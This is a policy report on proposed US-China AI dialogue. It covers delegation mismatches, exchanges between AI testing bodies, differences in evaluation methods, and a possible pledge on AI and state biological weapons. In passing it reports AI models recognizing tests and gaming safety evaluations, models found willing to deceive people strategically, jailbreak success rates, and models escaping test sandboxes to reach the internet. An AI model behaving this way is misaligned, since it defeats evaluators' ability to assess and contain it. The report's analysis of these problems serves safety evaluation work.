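The table lists the likely counterparts for either plan. Only the leads in the first row come from official statements about the AI talks. Neither government has published a list for the other functions, so those rows are inferences from each agency's domestic work.

| Function | United States | China | Main difficulty |
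|---|---|---|---|
| Lead negotiator | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Vice Premier He Lifeng | Both are economic officials, and neither runs the agencies that test AI or use it in war |
| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry | A good match, but neither has much technical staff |
| Model testing | CAISI | CnAISDA | A government office faces a network of institutions |
| Industry regulation | No federal AI regulator; CAISI has voluntary agreements with developers | Cyberspace Administration of China | One side can give companies orders and the other mostly has to ask |
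| Cyber | Department of Homeland Security | Cyberspace Administration; Ministry of Public Security for crime | Each side suspects the other's government of hacking it |
| Military | Pentagon | Central Military Commission, with the defense ministry handling foreign contacts | Civilian negotiators cannot commit the Chinese armed forces |

Bessent and He both handle economic policy, but He, as a vice premier, supervises several ministries, while Bessent runs one department and has to persuade the others. CAISI, which would have to supply the expertise for an exchange on testing, belongs to the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick. AsiaOne reports that Bessent has spoken openly of differences between Treasury's views on chip restrictions and Lutnick's, though he played them down after Shenzhen. If the two departments fell out again, Bessent might be unable to deliver meetings he had promised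 with CAISI's testers.

He also has more than one American counterpart. At the New York talks he met both Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer (财新网, *中美经贸磋商在纽约举行 并就人工智能问题举行对话*, 2026). In early November, Greer spoke to him by video. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Greer's office said he had pressed China to keep its promises on farm purchases and rare earths, while Xinhua said the Chinese had complained about American trade restrictions. The vice premier was due to oversee talks on AI safety two weeks later.

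The mismatch over regulation would show as soon as the two sides discussed checks before release. The Cyberspace Administration can require a company to pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public. CAISI is part of a standards agency and has no power to stop a release, so American companies cooperate with it voluntarily. This difference would hardly affect an exchange of methods, but it would affect any commitment that all leading models undergo a certain test, because Beijing could enforce it and the White House might need Congress to pass a law.

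On cyber defense, the American side at least has recent instructions. In his June 2026 order on AI, Trump told agencies to prioritize defending government networks and gave part of this work to the secretary of homeland security (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)). But the people who know most about intrusions often work for intelligence agencies, and neither country is likely to send them to a meeting with the other.

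The military gap is the hardest to close. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the cabinet in which He serves. Even the defense minister does not command troops. According to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a US memorandum from the same month directs the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping systems controllable and lines of accountability clear. A Pentagon official could explain how this works in practice, but Bessent is poorly placed to, and He could not answer for the Chinese forces at all.

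### The complaint about Geneva

Mismatched delegations have already damaged one meeting, at least by the American account. MacCarthy and Schonander write that Washington sent technical experts to Geneva in May 2024, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. As a result, they say, the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

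The contrast was less stark than this suggests, since Chhabra and Center worked on technology policy and were not engineers. The makeup of the Chinese team may also have reflected Beijing's priorities more than it shaped the talks. Beijing wanted to discuss chip controls, so it had reason to send people who could. Chinese computer scientists under the same instructions would also have raised chips, so better delegations help only when both governments have already accepted the agenda.

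In July, China was rumored to be considering sending Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. MacCarthy and Schonander feared that this would make the first session somewhat political, a worry that was still reasonable then. China sent He Lifeng instead. An official of Cai's rank might have had one advantage over He Lifeng, since the Standing Committee ranks above both the economic ministries and the security agencies.

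### Ways to repair the mismatches

The quickest fix is a mixed delegation, which MacCarthy and Schonander recommend. Each side would send experts along with officials senior enough to make decisions. This needs no new institution, and the two governments could do it at their next meeting. But junior experts tend to say little in front of senior officials, particularly about their own country's failures, so the experts would also need time to meet without them.

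The working groups that Godek and Elmgren propose would give them that time. Testers from both countries could meet in the spring and cyber specialists in the autumn, without waiting for Bessent and He. But working groups are just as vulnerable to politics. The two countries set up one on cybersecurity in 2013, and China suspended it the next year after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. An AI group that discussed real intrusions would face the same risk.

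To address the gap at the top, each country would name an economic lead and a security lead, and either pair could take up what the other could not settle. The Strategic and Economic Dialogue worked this way from 2009 to 2016, led by the secretaries of state and the treasury for the United States and a state councilor and a vice premier for China. It met every year and continued through several disputes, but it grew so large that speeches took up much of each meeting. For AI, a security lead from China's foreign ministry would be a partial solution at best, since Chinese diplomats do not speak for the armed forces either.

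A single permanent office on each side would be the most thorough option. Its staff would know every agency at home, keep the list of contacts current and remember what the other side had said two years earlier. The office could also run the incident channel, so that the people who met every few months would also answer the phone. The difficulty would be giving each office enough authority. The American office would have to get Treasury, Commerce and the Pentagon to act quickly, and the Chinese office would have to do the same with the internet regulator and the military. Few new offices in either capital have had such power, and creating one could take a year or more.

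The United States and China can make these repairs in sequence. Mixed delegations could begin in a few weeks, and working groups could form once the two sides agree on topics. The case for permanent offices will be stronger if the incident channel is used regularly.

### Economic or security officials in the lead

Economic officials have a large advantage because they are already meeting. The September session was part of an eighth round of talks, and the two sides kept talking despite American accusations of model theft and new chip restrictions. Both governments want something from the trade relationship, so each has something to lose by walking out. Security talks lack that incentive, and Beijing tends to cancel military meetings first when it wants to show displeasure, as it did in 1999 and 2022. Security officials, who spend their careers guarding secrets, may also be the least willing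 to discuss how a model failed.

The drawback is that AI safety would then be negotiated alongside tariffs and soybeans. MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of the AI talks, and so does McGuire, who favors tighter controls. Bessent and He can put chips and safety on separate agendas, but they would be negotiating both, so a refusal on one could affect the other. China could offer an AI session in exchange for a tariff cut, and the United States could do the same for a concession it wanted. The most dangerous cases, such as a drone opening fire or a false missile warning, also fall outside the responsibilities of economic officials.

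Bessent and He should probably stay in charge for now, mainly because changing leads would delay the talks by months and might end them. Each should have a deputy from the security side who sets the agenda on cyber incidents and loss of control. The two defense establishments should handle military AI in the maritime talks and under the crisis communication memorandum they have agreed to conclude, provided that both send someone who understands the software.

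The trade truce runs out in January, and whether it continues will probably depend on the Miami summit in mid-December. If the trade talks fail, the AI meetings could easily stop too, unless the two leaders have by then given the dialogue its own schedule and staff.

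## Exchanges between the bodies that test AI models

Exchanging testing practices depends less on ministers than the other two items on Bessent's agenda for the AI dialogue, because specialists could do most of the work. Beijing has not publicly matched Bessent's offer, but it worries about many of the same dangers. Its September 2025 AI safety framework covers models that help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves beyond human control, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, Foreign Affairs, 2026). The harder problems are that the two countries' testers are very different organizations and that some of their work would be dangerous to share.

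### Who does the testing

The main US government body that tests AI models is CAISI, a research unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its published tests of Chinese models carry the old name. According to its careers page, its small teams test leading companies' models before release, look for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological abilities, study the security of AI agents, and compare American models with foreign ones.

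ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget of the US center, CAISI, at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months, so the head of NIST is filling in. By August, CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask why, citing press reports that CAISI was not allowed to publish. At the end of September, none of its teams was hiring.

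In October, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some critics fear the White House will tone down the center's findings to suit the industry, while others hope the center will gain money and influence. The move could also help an exchange with China by speeding up decisions, but it would give Chinese scientists less reason to regard CAISI's results as neutral.

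CnAISDA, the Chinese counterpart, is not a government agency. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published by AI Frontiers, notes that its Chinese name means "network". According to Tsinghua University, its founders include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, and that it did not test models itself. Its exact relationship with the government was unclear.

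CnAISDA's influence comes from its people, who include Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. CnAISDA's member institutes do the testing. In July 2025, the Shanghai laboratory tested 18 language models in seven risk areas and found signs that several would deceive people strategically, according to Knight and Singer. CAICT and the Beijing academy also run tests, though Singer and colleagues say that the quality and content of such work are sometimes unclear. The government has started to build its own benchmark, or standard set of test tasks. The benchmark's subjects include data leaks and false answers, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026), but these are not the dangers that most worry Washington.

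Chinese AI companies publish few safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released since 2021 by nine leading developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and nine of those had one by launch. The companies may have run more tests privately.

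| Body | Legal status | Power over developers | Published tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Research unit of a US standards agency | None; works through voluntary agreements | Several Chinese models, most recently Kimi K3 in July 2026 |
| CnAISDA | Network of institutions with unclear government ties | None known | None of its own |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | None known | 18 models in seven risk areas, July 2025 |
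| CAICT | Think tank within China's industry ministry | Runs a voluntary safety pledge | Tests models, but the details are sometimes unclear |
| Nine leading Chinese developers | Companies | Control their own models until release | Safety results for 31 of 857 models |

### Why two laboratories can disagree about one model

An evaluation starts with a set of tasks, such as the 285 hacking puzzles behind one of CAISI's cyber tests. The testers then choose the model's instructions and tools, how many attempts it gets, and how many tokens (small pieces of text) it may use, which limits how long it can work. A scoring rule turns the model's output into a number. If someone has to act on the result, there is also a threshold, a score above which the model needs stronger safeguards or should not be released.

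Each of these choices can change a test's result. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results were level with those of American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI found the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of the difference came from the choice of tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent, seven points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, it scored 44 percent and trailed by 34 points. Public problems may have been in the models' training data, although the two benchmarks also test different skills.

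To guard against bias, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model correctly. Yet it acknowledges that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and token budgets.

CAISI combines the benchmarks with a statistical model borrowed from school exams. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one-half when ability matches difficulty. On the published scale, each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. The scores also depend on CAISI's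 decision to weight five fields equally. A laboratory that gave more weight to mathematics, where the two models were within a few points of each other, would report a smaller gap.

The testing method alone can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose both countries agree that a model needs extra safeguards if it solves at least 40 percent of 50 hacking tasks. The model always solves 10 of them, has a 50 percent chance of solving each of another 16 on any given attempt, and never solves the remaining 24.

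An American laboratory gives it one attempt at each task. On average it solves 10 + 16 × 1/2 = 18 tasks, or 36 percent. A Chinese laboratory allows three attempts and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of failing three times in a row is 1/8, so the average is 10 + 16 × 7/8 = 24 tasks, or 48 percent. The model passes as safe in the United States but needs extra safeguards in China, though neither laboratory made a mistake. Even with one attempt per task, the model would reach 20 tasks by chance in about 23 percent of test runs.

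Allowing three attempts is better for assessing the risk from a patient attacker, who can also try again, while allowing one is better for judging how reliably a model works. The same question arose with a real model in July 2026, when British and American testers gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ten attempts to take over a simulated corporate network. It succeeded once. Whether the model counts as dangerous depends on whether the rule uses its best attempt or its average.

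The language used in a test can also change the result. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Safeguards against dangerous requests could also vary by language, and a laboratory that tests in only one would miss the difference.

A newer difficulty is that models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that one test scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the laboratory with the less realistic scenarios will give it the better safety score.

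### How Beijing may see CAISI's tests

CAISI has tested Chinese models since 2025, without any Chinese partner. Its first report, on DeepSeek, found that the company's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Knight and Singer cite its findings that one DeepSeek model accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models, and that standard tricks for getting around safeguards worked 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems.

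Lutnick presented that report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk. CAISI's official page also lists among the center's tasks testing "adversary" systems for back doors and working to ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". A Chinese official who read it could reasonably conclude that CAISI has good engineers but exists to promote American AI.

The engineers' findings are more balanced than the way they were presented. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release. NIST (2026) added that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack or trick than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. Chinese developers could use such findings to improve their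 safeguards.

CAISI can download most leading Chinese models and run them on its own computers, but Chinese testers cannot do this with the best American models because their weights are secret. MacCarthy and Schonander mention that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Washington can therefore publish detailed reports on Chinese models, while Beijing has little chance to produce similar reports on the best American ones.

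The tests also covered censorship, on which the two governments are unlikely to agree. Khanna objects that CAISI has stopped publishing those results and wants it to resume. The results would be useful to American users of Chinese models, but leaving them out makes an exchange between testers easier, because few Chinese scientists could discuss them freely with a foreign government.

### What could be exchanged

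Knight and Singer want the two countries to share their methods of looking for dangers but not their findings. Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing" for incidents, but the idea suits tests equally well. According to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he would build the exchange piece by piece, partly from public information, instead of first negotiating what each side must disclose.

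*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks for governments that do joint safety research with a rival. The research could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to sabotage shared systems. The paper concludes that rivals could cooperate more easily on shared protocols and on ways to verify claims about AI systems than on evaluations. But evaluations involve many kinds of information, and some are much safer to share than others.

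The safest things to exchange are vocabulary and a common format for reporting results. A one-page form could state how many attempts a model had, its token budget, its tools, the language of the test and whether its safeguards were on. In the hypothetical example, the form would have shown why one laboratory reported 36 percent and the other 48. The two sides would also have to settle which dangers a "safety" test covers, since the Chinese term also covers security. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* notes that CnAISDA also puts unusual emphasis on AI development. Agreed terms would help somewhat in an emergency, because an engineer reading a warning from the other country would know what its test results meant.

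General test methods are slightly more sensitive. Knight and Singer suggest discussing how to organize red teams, the groups that try to break a model's safeguards, and when another AI model could do this work instead of human experts. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at the event China Daily covered that the two sides could compare how they test for loss of control, how they test models that can recognize a test, and how they build sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain a model during testing. Both countries have a reason to discuss sandboxes. OpenAI's models have escaped from theirs, and in August the Chinese model Kimi K3 escaped a test environment and reached the open internet, according to press reports that Khanna cites.

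Knight and Singer would keep specific tactics out of these talks, but it isn't always easy to tell a method from a tactic. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Testers use this instruction to measure the most a model can do, and developers now build it into some products because it improves answers.

Results on open-weight models are easy to share because anyone can download the model and repeat the test. CAISI and a Chinese institute could also warn each other's developers about a weakness before publishing it. The exact prompts that defeat a safeguard should remain private, since copies of the model are already in circulation. The warnings would have limited value because, as NIST points out, people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around even effective safeguards.

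Joint tests would require more trust, but harmless tasks can stand in for dangerous ones. Knight and Singer describe experiments in a secure laboratory to test whether AI helps people make a weapon. Researchers with different levels of experience would try to make a harmless substance, some with a model's help and others with published literature alone. The difference in speed and accuracy between the groups would measure the model's contribution. For cyber tests, the two sides could use an invented company network. Bucknall and colleagues warn that access to the other side's testing systems could allow sabotage, so each country should run the experiment on its own computers and exchange only the design and the scores.

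The testing bodies should not exchange dangerous test questions or unreleased models. A list of the hardest steps in making a pathogen would help someone trying to make one. Private questions also become much less useful once a developer can train a model on them. Unreleased models are among a company's most valuable secrets, and CAISI sees them only because their developers trust it. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments in which one side can test a model without revealing its questions. Such environments might one day allow more exchange, but neither government is likely to rely on them now.

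A sensible first project would combine the safer kinds of exchange. CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory could each choose an open-weight model from its own country and a set of harmless programming tasks. Each would test both models with its usual methods and then with a common one, and together they would explain any remaining differences in their results. China would examine an American model on equal terms, and neither side would have to reveal anything the other could not download.

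### Precedents among allies and rivals

In November 2024, the United States, Britain and several other countries launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, without China. Its members tried joint testing with two software packages, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, which is unrelated to the Chinese company of that name. The American and British institutes also jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. According to Knight and Singer, joint British and American tests have revealed common risks and gaps in technical capacity.

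The joint test of Kimi K3 by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI shows how quickly close partners can work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after the model's release and just before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The two bodies tested the model on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained control of the target machine, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

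The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. They noted that the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate way in, and that the model's overall cyber score came from a single benchmark. They had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so the comparison shows little about what an ordinary user could get from those models.

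Such speed depends on trust that Washington and Beijing do not have. A closer precedent dates from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both sides clearly gained from preventing accidents, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapon secrets. General methods for testing AI models can likewise be shared without revealing sensitive details, unlike the tactics that defeat a particular safeguard.

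Chinese and Western scientists already cooperate on AI safety. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Yao helps to convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese tests that resemble Western ones, including SALAD-Bench, which covers help with weapons and cyberattacks as well as psychological manipulation. The testers would therefore start with much shared knowledge, but academic papers rarely deal with unreleased models or classified threats, which cause the most difficulty between governments.

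### Objections

A good test can help a developer improve the ability it measures. For example, a team that wants a model to write better cyberattacks can use a detailed benchmark to tell whether each new version is an improvement. This is a strong reason to withhold tests of dangerous abilities, but a weaker reason to refuse all exchange, because Inspect and the browser benchmark are already public and Chinese developers can use them without contacting the US government.

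Exchanges can also leak secrets that have little to do with AI. To judge how much a model threatens a power grid, testers need to know where the grid is weak, and test questions about biology may reveal what a government knows about weapons. Testers can avoid most of this danger by using stand-in tasks. Limiting joint tests to models that anyone can download would also ease Beijing's fear that the exchanges could be used to spy on Chinese companies.

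Another complaint is that China would gain more from exchanges because it has less to offer. Knight and Singer concede that China lacks America's technical means of measuring catastrophic risks, and they want Beijing to invest in them. But the United States benefits if Chinese testers get better, because Americans can download Chinese models, and so can criminals who want to attack Americans. If a Chinese institute had found Kimi K3's weak safeguards before release, it could have asked Moonshot to strengthen them, while CAISI and its British partner could only report them afterward.

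It is uncertain whether Moonshot would have listened. CnAISDA cannot give orders to companies, and the low rate of published results suggests that developers feel little pressure to test openly. Bucknall and colleagues note that CAICT has issued voluntary safety commitments, which 17 companies signed in the first round, but a company that signs them may still be unwilling to delay a profitable release. CnAISDA's lack of authority hardly matters for an exchange of methods, but if the two sides wanted developers to act on the results, China would need to bring in the Cyberspace Administration or the industry ministry.

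CAISI's limitations may be the more immediate obstacle. It employs only US citizens, so the two sides would have to meet and exchange documents instead of swapping staff. More seriously, CAISI has stopped publishing its findings, so it will struggle to get permission to discuss them with Chinese scientists. The White House could solve this with a short written list of what CAISI may share, starting with reporting formats and tests of open-weight models. Beijing would need to name the institute that will do the work, because CnAISDA can send impressive delegates to a meeting but has no laboratory of its own to repeat tests.

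## A joint statement on AI and state biological weapons programs

An exchange between testers could show both governments how a model might help a terrorist who wants a biological weapon, but it would not stop either government from using the same model to develop one in its own laboratories. Two proposals address these dangers, and they are often confused. Under the first, the United States and China would cooperate to keep terrorists and criminals from getting AI help with pathogens. Under the second, each government would promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

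Cooperation against terrorists has many supporters. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls on the two governments to seek common ground on keeping biological weapons from "bad actors". An article in The Diplomat (2024) makes a similar case, citing the danger of militant groups, and *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks* (Goldsmith) extends the argument to open-weight models. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes misuse by non-state actors as perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. Bessent's proposed protocol of May 2026 also aimed to prevent such misuse.

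Existing proposals give the state-level pledge much less support. Paul Triolo's proposed red lines included biosecurity, but in the passage that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he does not specify whether the red lines would bind the governments' own laboratories. MacCarthy and Schonander see the human-control pledge as a model for later understandings but do not apply it to biological weapons. Neither proposal includes wording that Trump and Xi could adopt. The case for a pledge therefore rests mostly on analogy. If the two countries could promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, they could presumably promise to keep AI out of biological weapons work, which is already illegal.

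### What the Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. It had 189 member states in December 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). The United States was a founding member, and China joined in 1984.

In Article I, each member promises "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. Article II requires members to destroy what they already have or turn it to peaceful use.

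Legality thus depends mainly on purpose. A laboratory may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but keeping the same bacteria is illegal if the people who run the laboratory intend to use them as a weapon. This makes the ban very broad. Members have agreed at their review conferences that it covers artificial agents as well as natural ones, so a pathogen designed with AI for use as a weapon is already illegal.

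The ban is also hard to police because it depends on purpose, and an inspector looking at a fermentation tank cannot see what its owner wants it for. The same equipment and processes can produce a medicine or a weapon, and some experts increasingly believe true verification may be impossible (Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*).

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and in 2023 it had a budget of about $2.1 million and a support staff of four. By contrast, inspectors for the Chemical Weapons Convention had visited Chinese sites 701 times by the end of 2024, according to a Chinese Foreign Ministry white paper. Members of the biological treaty rely on annual reports about their laboratories, outbreaks and defensive research, which they agreed to exchange in 1987. Just over 110 of the 186 members sent one in 2024, according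 to the State Department (2025).

### The dispute over verification since 2001

Negotiators spent seven years on a protocol to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention, until the George W. Bush administration rejected it in 2001, Responsible Statecraft recounts. The United States argued that site visits would not catch a determined cheater and might expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefense laboratories. China regretted the failure. Twenty years later, it issued a joint statement with Russia blaming the deadlock on the American withdrawal, China Daily reported.

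The Biden administration did not return to the protocol but looked for other measures. *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the U.S. Approach* (2021) called for new ways to increase transparency and compliance and urged delegations to drop their "all-or-nothing mindsets". In December 2022, the Convention's members set up a working group to consider measures to strengthen it, including legally binding ones.

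Beijing still wants the protocol. Shen (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, told a UN committee that a verification mechanism is "the most effective means" of ensuring compliance, and the white paper supports a legally binding text. China's record under the chemical treaty suggests that it can accept inspectors in civilian factories. But American opposition has made Beijing's position easy to hold, since it has never had to prove its commitment by opening a military biology laboratory.

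### Trump's proposal for AI verification

Trump seemed to reverse the American position on September 23, 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". But the White House published no plan, and the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026).

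American officials soon described something looser. In October, the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. At the Convention's meetings in Geneva that December, the American delegation submitted no working paper but held a lunchtime side event. The official flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first topic.

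Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the event that AI could help countries fill out their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen DNA orders. These tasks are useful, but none would show whether a state is hiding a weapons program. According to The Trench, DiNanno mentioned verification only in the last paragraph of his remarks and did not connect it with AI. The speakers also sidestepped questions about how to establish that an AI verification tool works.

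AI could plausibly compare a country's publications, purchases and declared laboratories to find inconsistencies, but it could not determine what a scientist intends. If the tool were American, Beijing would also have to trust software built by its rival, and Washington would be unlikely to accept a Chinese tool.

The wider negotiations are not much further along. Russia blocked the agenda of the members' meeting in December 2025, and the working group extended its talks into 2026. By September 1, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for the 2027 review conference, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but still disagreed about controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology.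 An earlier draft report included a proposal for another working group on verification.

Both governments say they support verification, but they mean different things by it. They would probably never agree on a joint statement that tried to resolve this difference. Negotiators could leave verification out, or include only a sentence supporting the talks in Geneva.

### What each government suspects

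In its April 2025 annual report on other countries' compliance with arms control commitments, the State Department concludes that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programs and are violating the Convention. The department has "concerns" about Chinese military research on toxins, including marine toxins, but does not accuse China of having an offensive program today.

The department does assess that China had a biological weapons program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. If so, the program continued for several years after China joined the treaty. The department has no information showing that China ever destroyed what the program made, and it complains that China's annual reports omit both the old production sites and the marine toxin research.

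The Chinese Foreign Ministry replies that China has always carried out its obligations "in an earnest manner" and has submitted a report every year since 1989. The State Department agrees that China submits the reports, so the dispute is about what they leave out. In their 2021 statement, Beijing and Moscow also objected to American military biological work abroad.

The American report's one sentence on AI states that China "probably is capable of using" publicly available AI tools to advance work with potential weapons applications, which is true of almost any country with competent biologists. Within days, the Washington Times (2025) reported this capability as actual use, writing that the Chinese military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort". At the time, there was no bilateral pledge for China to have broken.

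### What American and Chinese experts have signed

Experts from the two countries have found it much easier to agree about terrorists than about state weapons programs. In February 2026, Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, signed the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). According to NTI, the statement came out of a Track 2 meeting in Beijing in November 2025, attended by people from universities, companies and nongovernmental organizations.

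The two organizations make seven requests of "the international community". The most concrete is for laws requiring companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen orders and customers. They also want technical safeguards in AI tools for biology, joint assessments of new risks, and common standards for overseeing research that could do harm as well as good. Another request concerns mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which both organizations believe nobody should create. The remaining two are to make non-state misuse a shared priority and to train young biosecurity specialists.

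The text mentions neither state programs nor the Convention. NTI and CACDA do not explain the omission, but three reasons seem likely. Neither side has to accuse the other when the threat is a terrorist. Each country can screen DNA orders under its own laws without learning anything about the other's laboratories. Private organizations also can't make promises on behalf of military biologists.

The statement is only weak evidence of what the governments would sign, because neither has adopted it and mandatory screening would impose costs on companies in both countries. It does show that state weapons programs are the difficult part of the subject, since the experts left out the programs that governments have run even though they could agree on the dangers of an organism that does not exist.

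### Whether AI helps with biological work

Most studies of AI and biological risk measure how much a model helps beginners. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, even though they could search the internet. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and outperformed 94 percent of the experts. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that beginners with access to language models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without access.

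The advantage nearly disappeared in a real laboratory. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with either language models or the internet alone. The tasks were harmless but required skills used in virus research. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

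The AI group did do somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be a sizable benefit or none. Their trial ran from June to August 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, so the result should not reassure anyone about current models.

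Developers are already acting on the risk. MacCarthy and Schonander note that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that block sensitive biology questions. They also cite an evaluation in which the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

These findings matter less for a state program. A government can hire virologists, so it gains little from a model that coaches beginners. It can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model or train its own, and nobody screens the DNA it makes in its own laboratories. Nearly everything NTI and CACDA recommend would not affect such a program, which is the best reason to consider a separate promise by governments.

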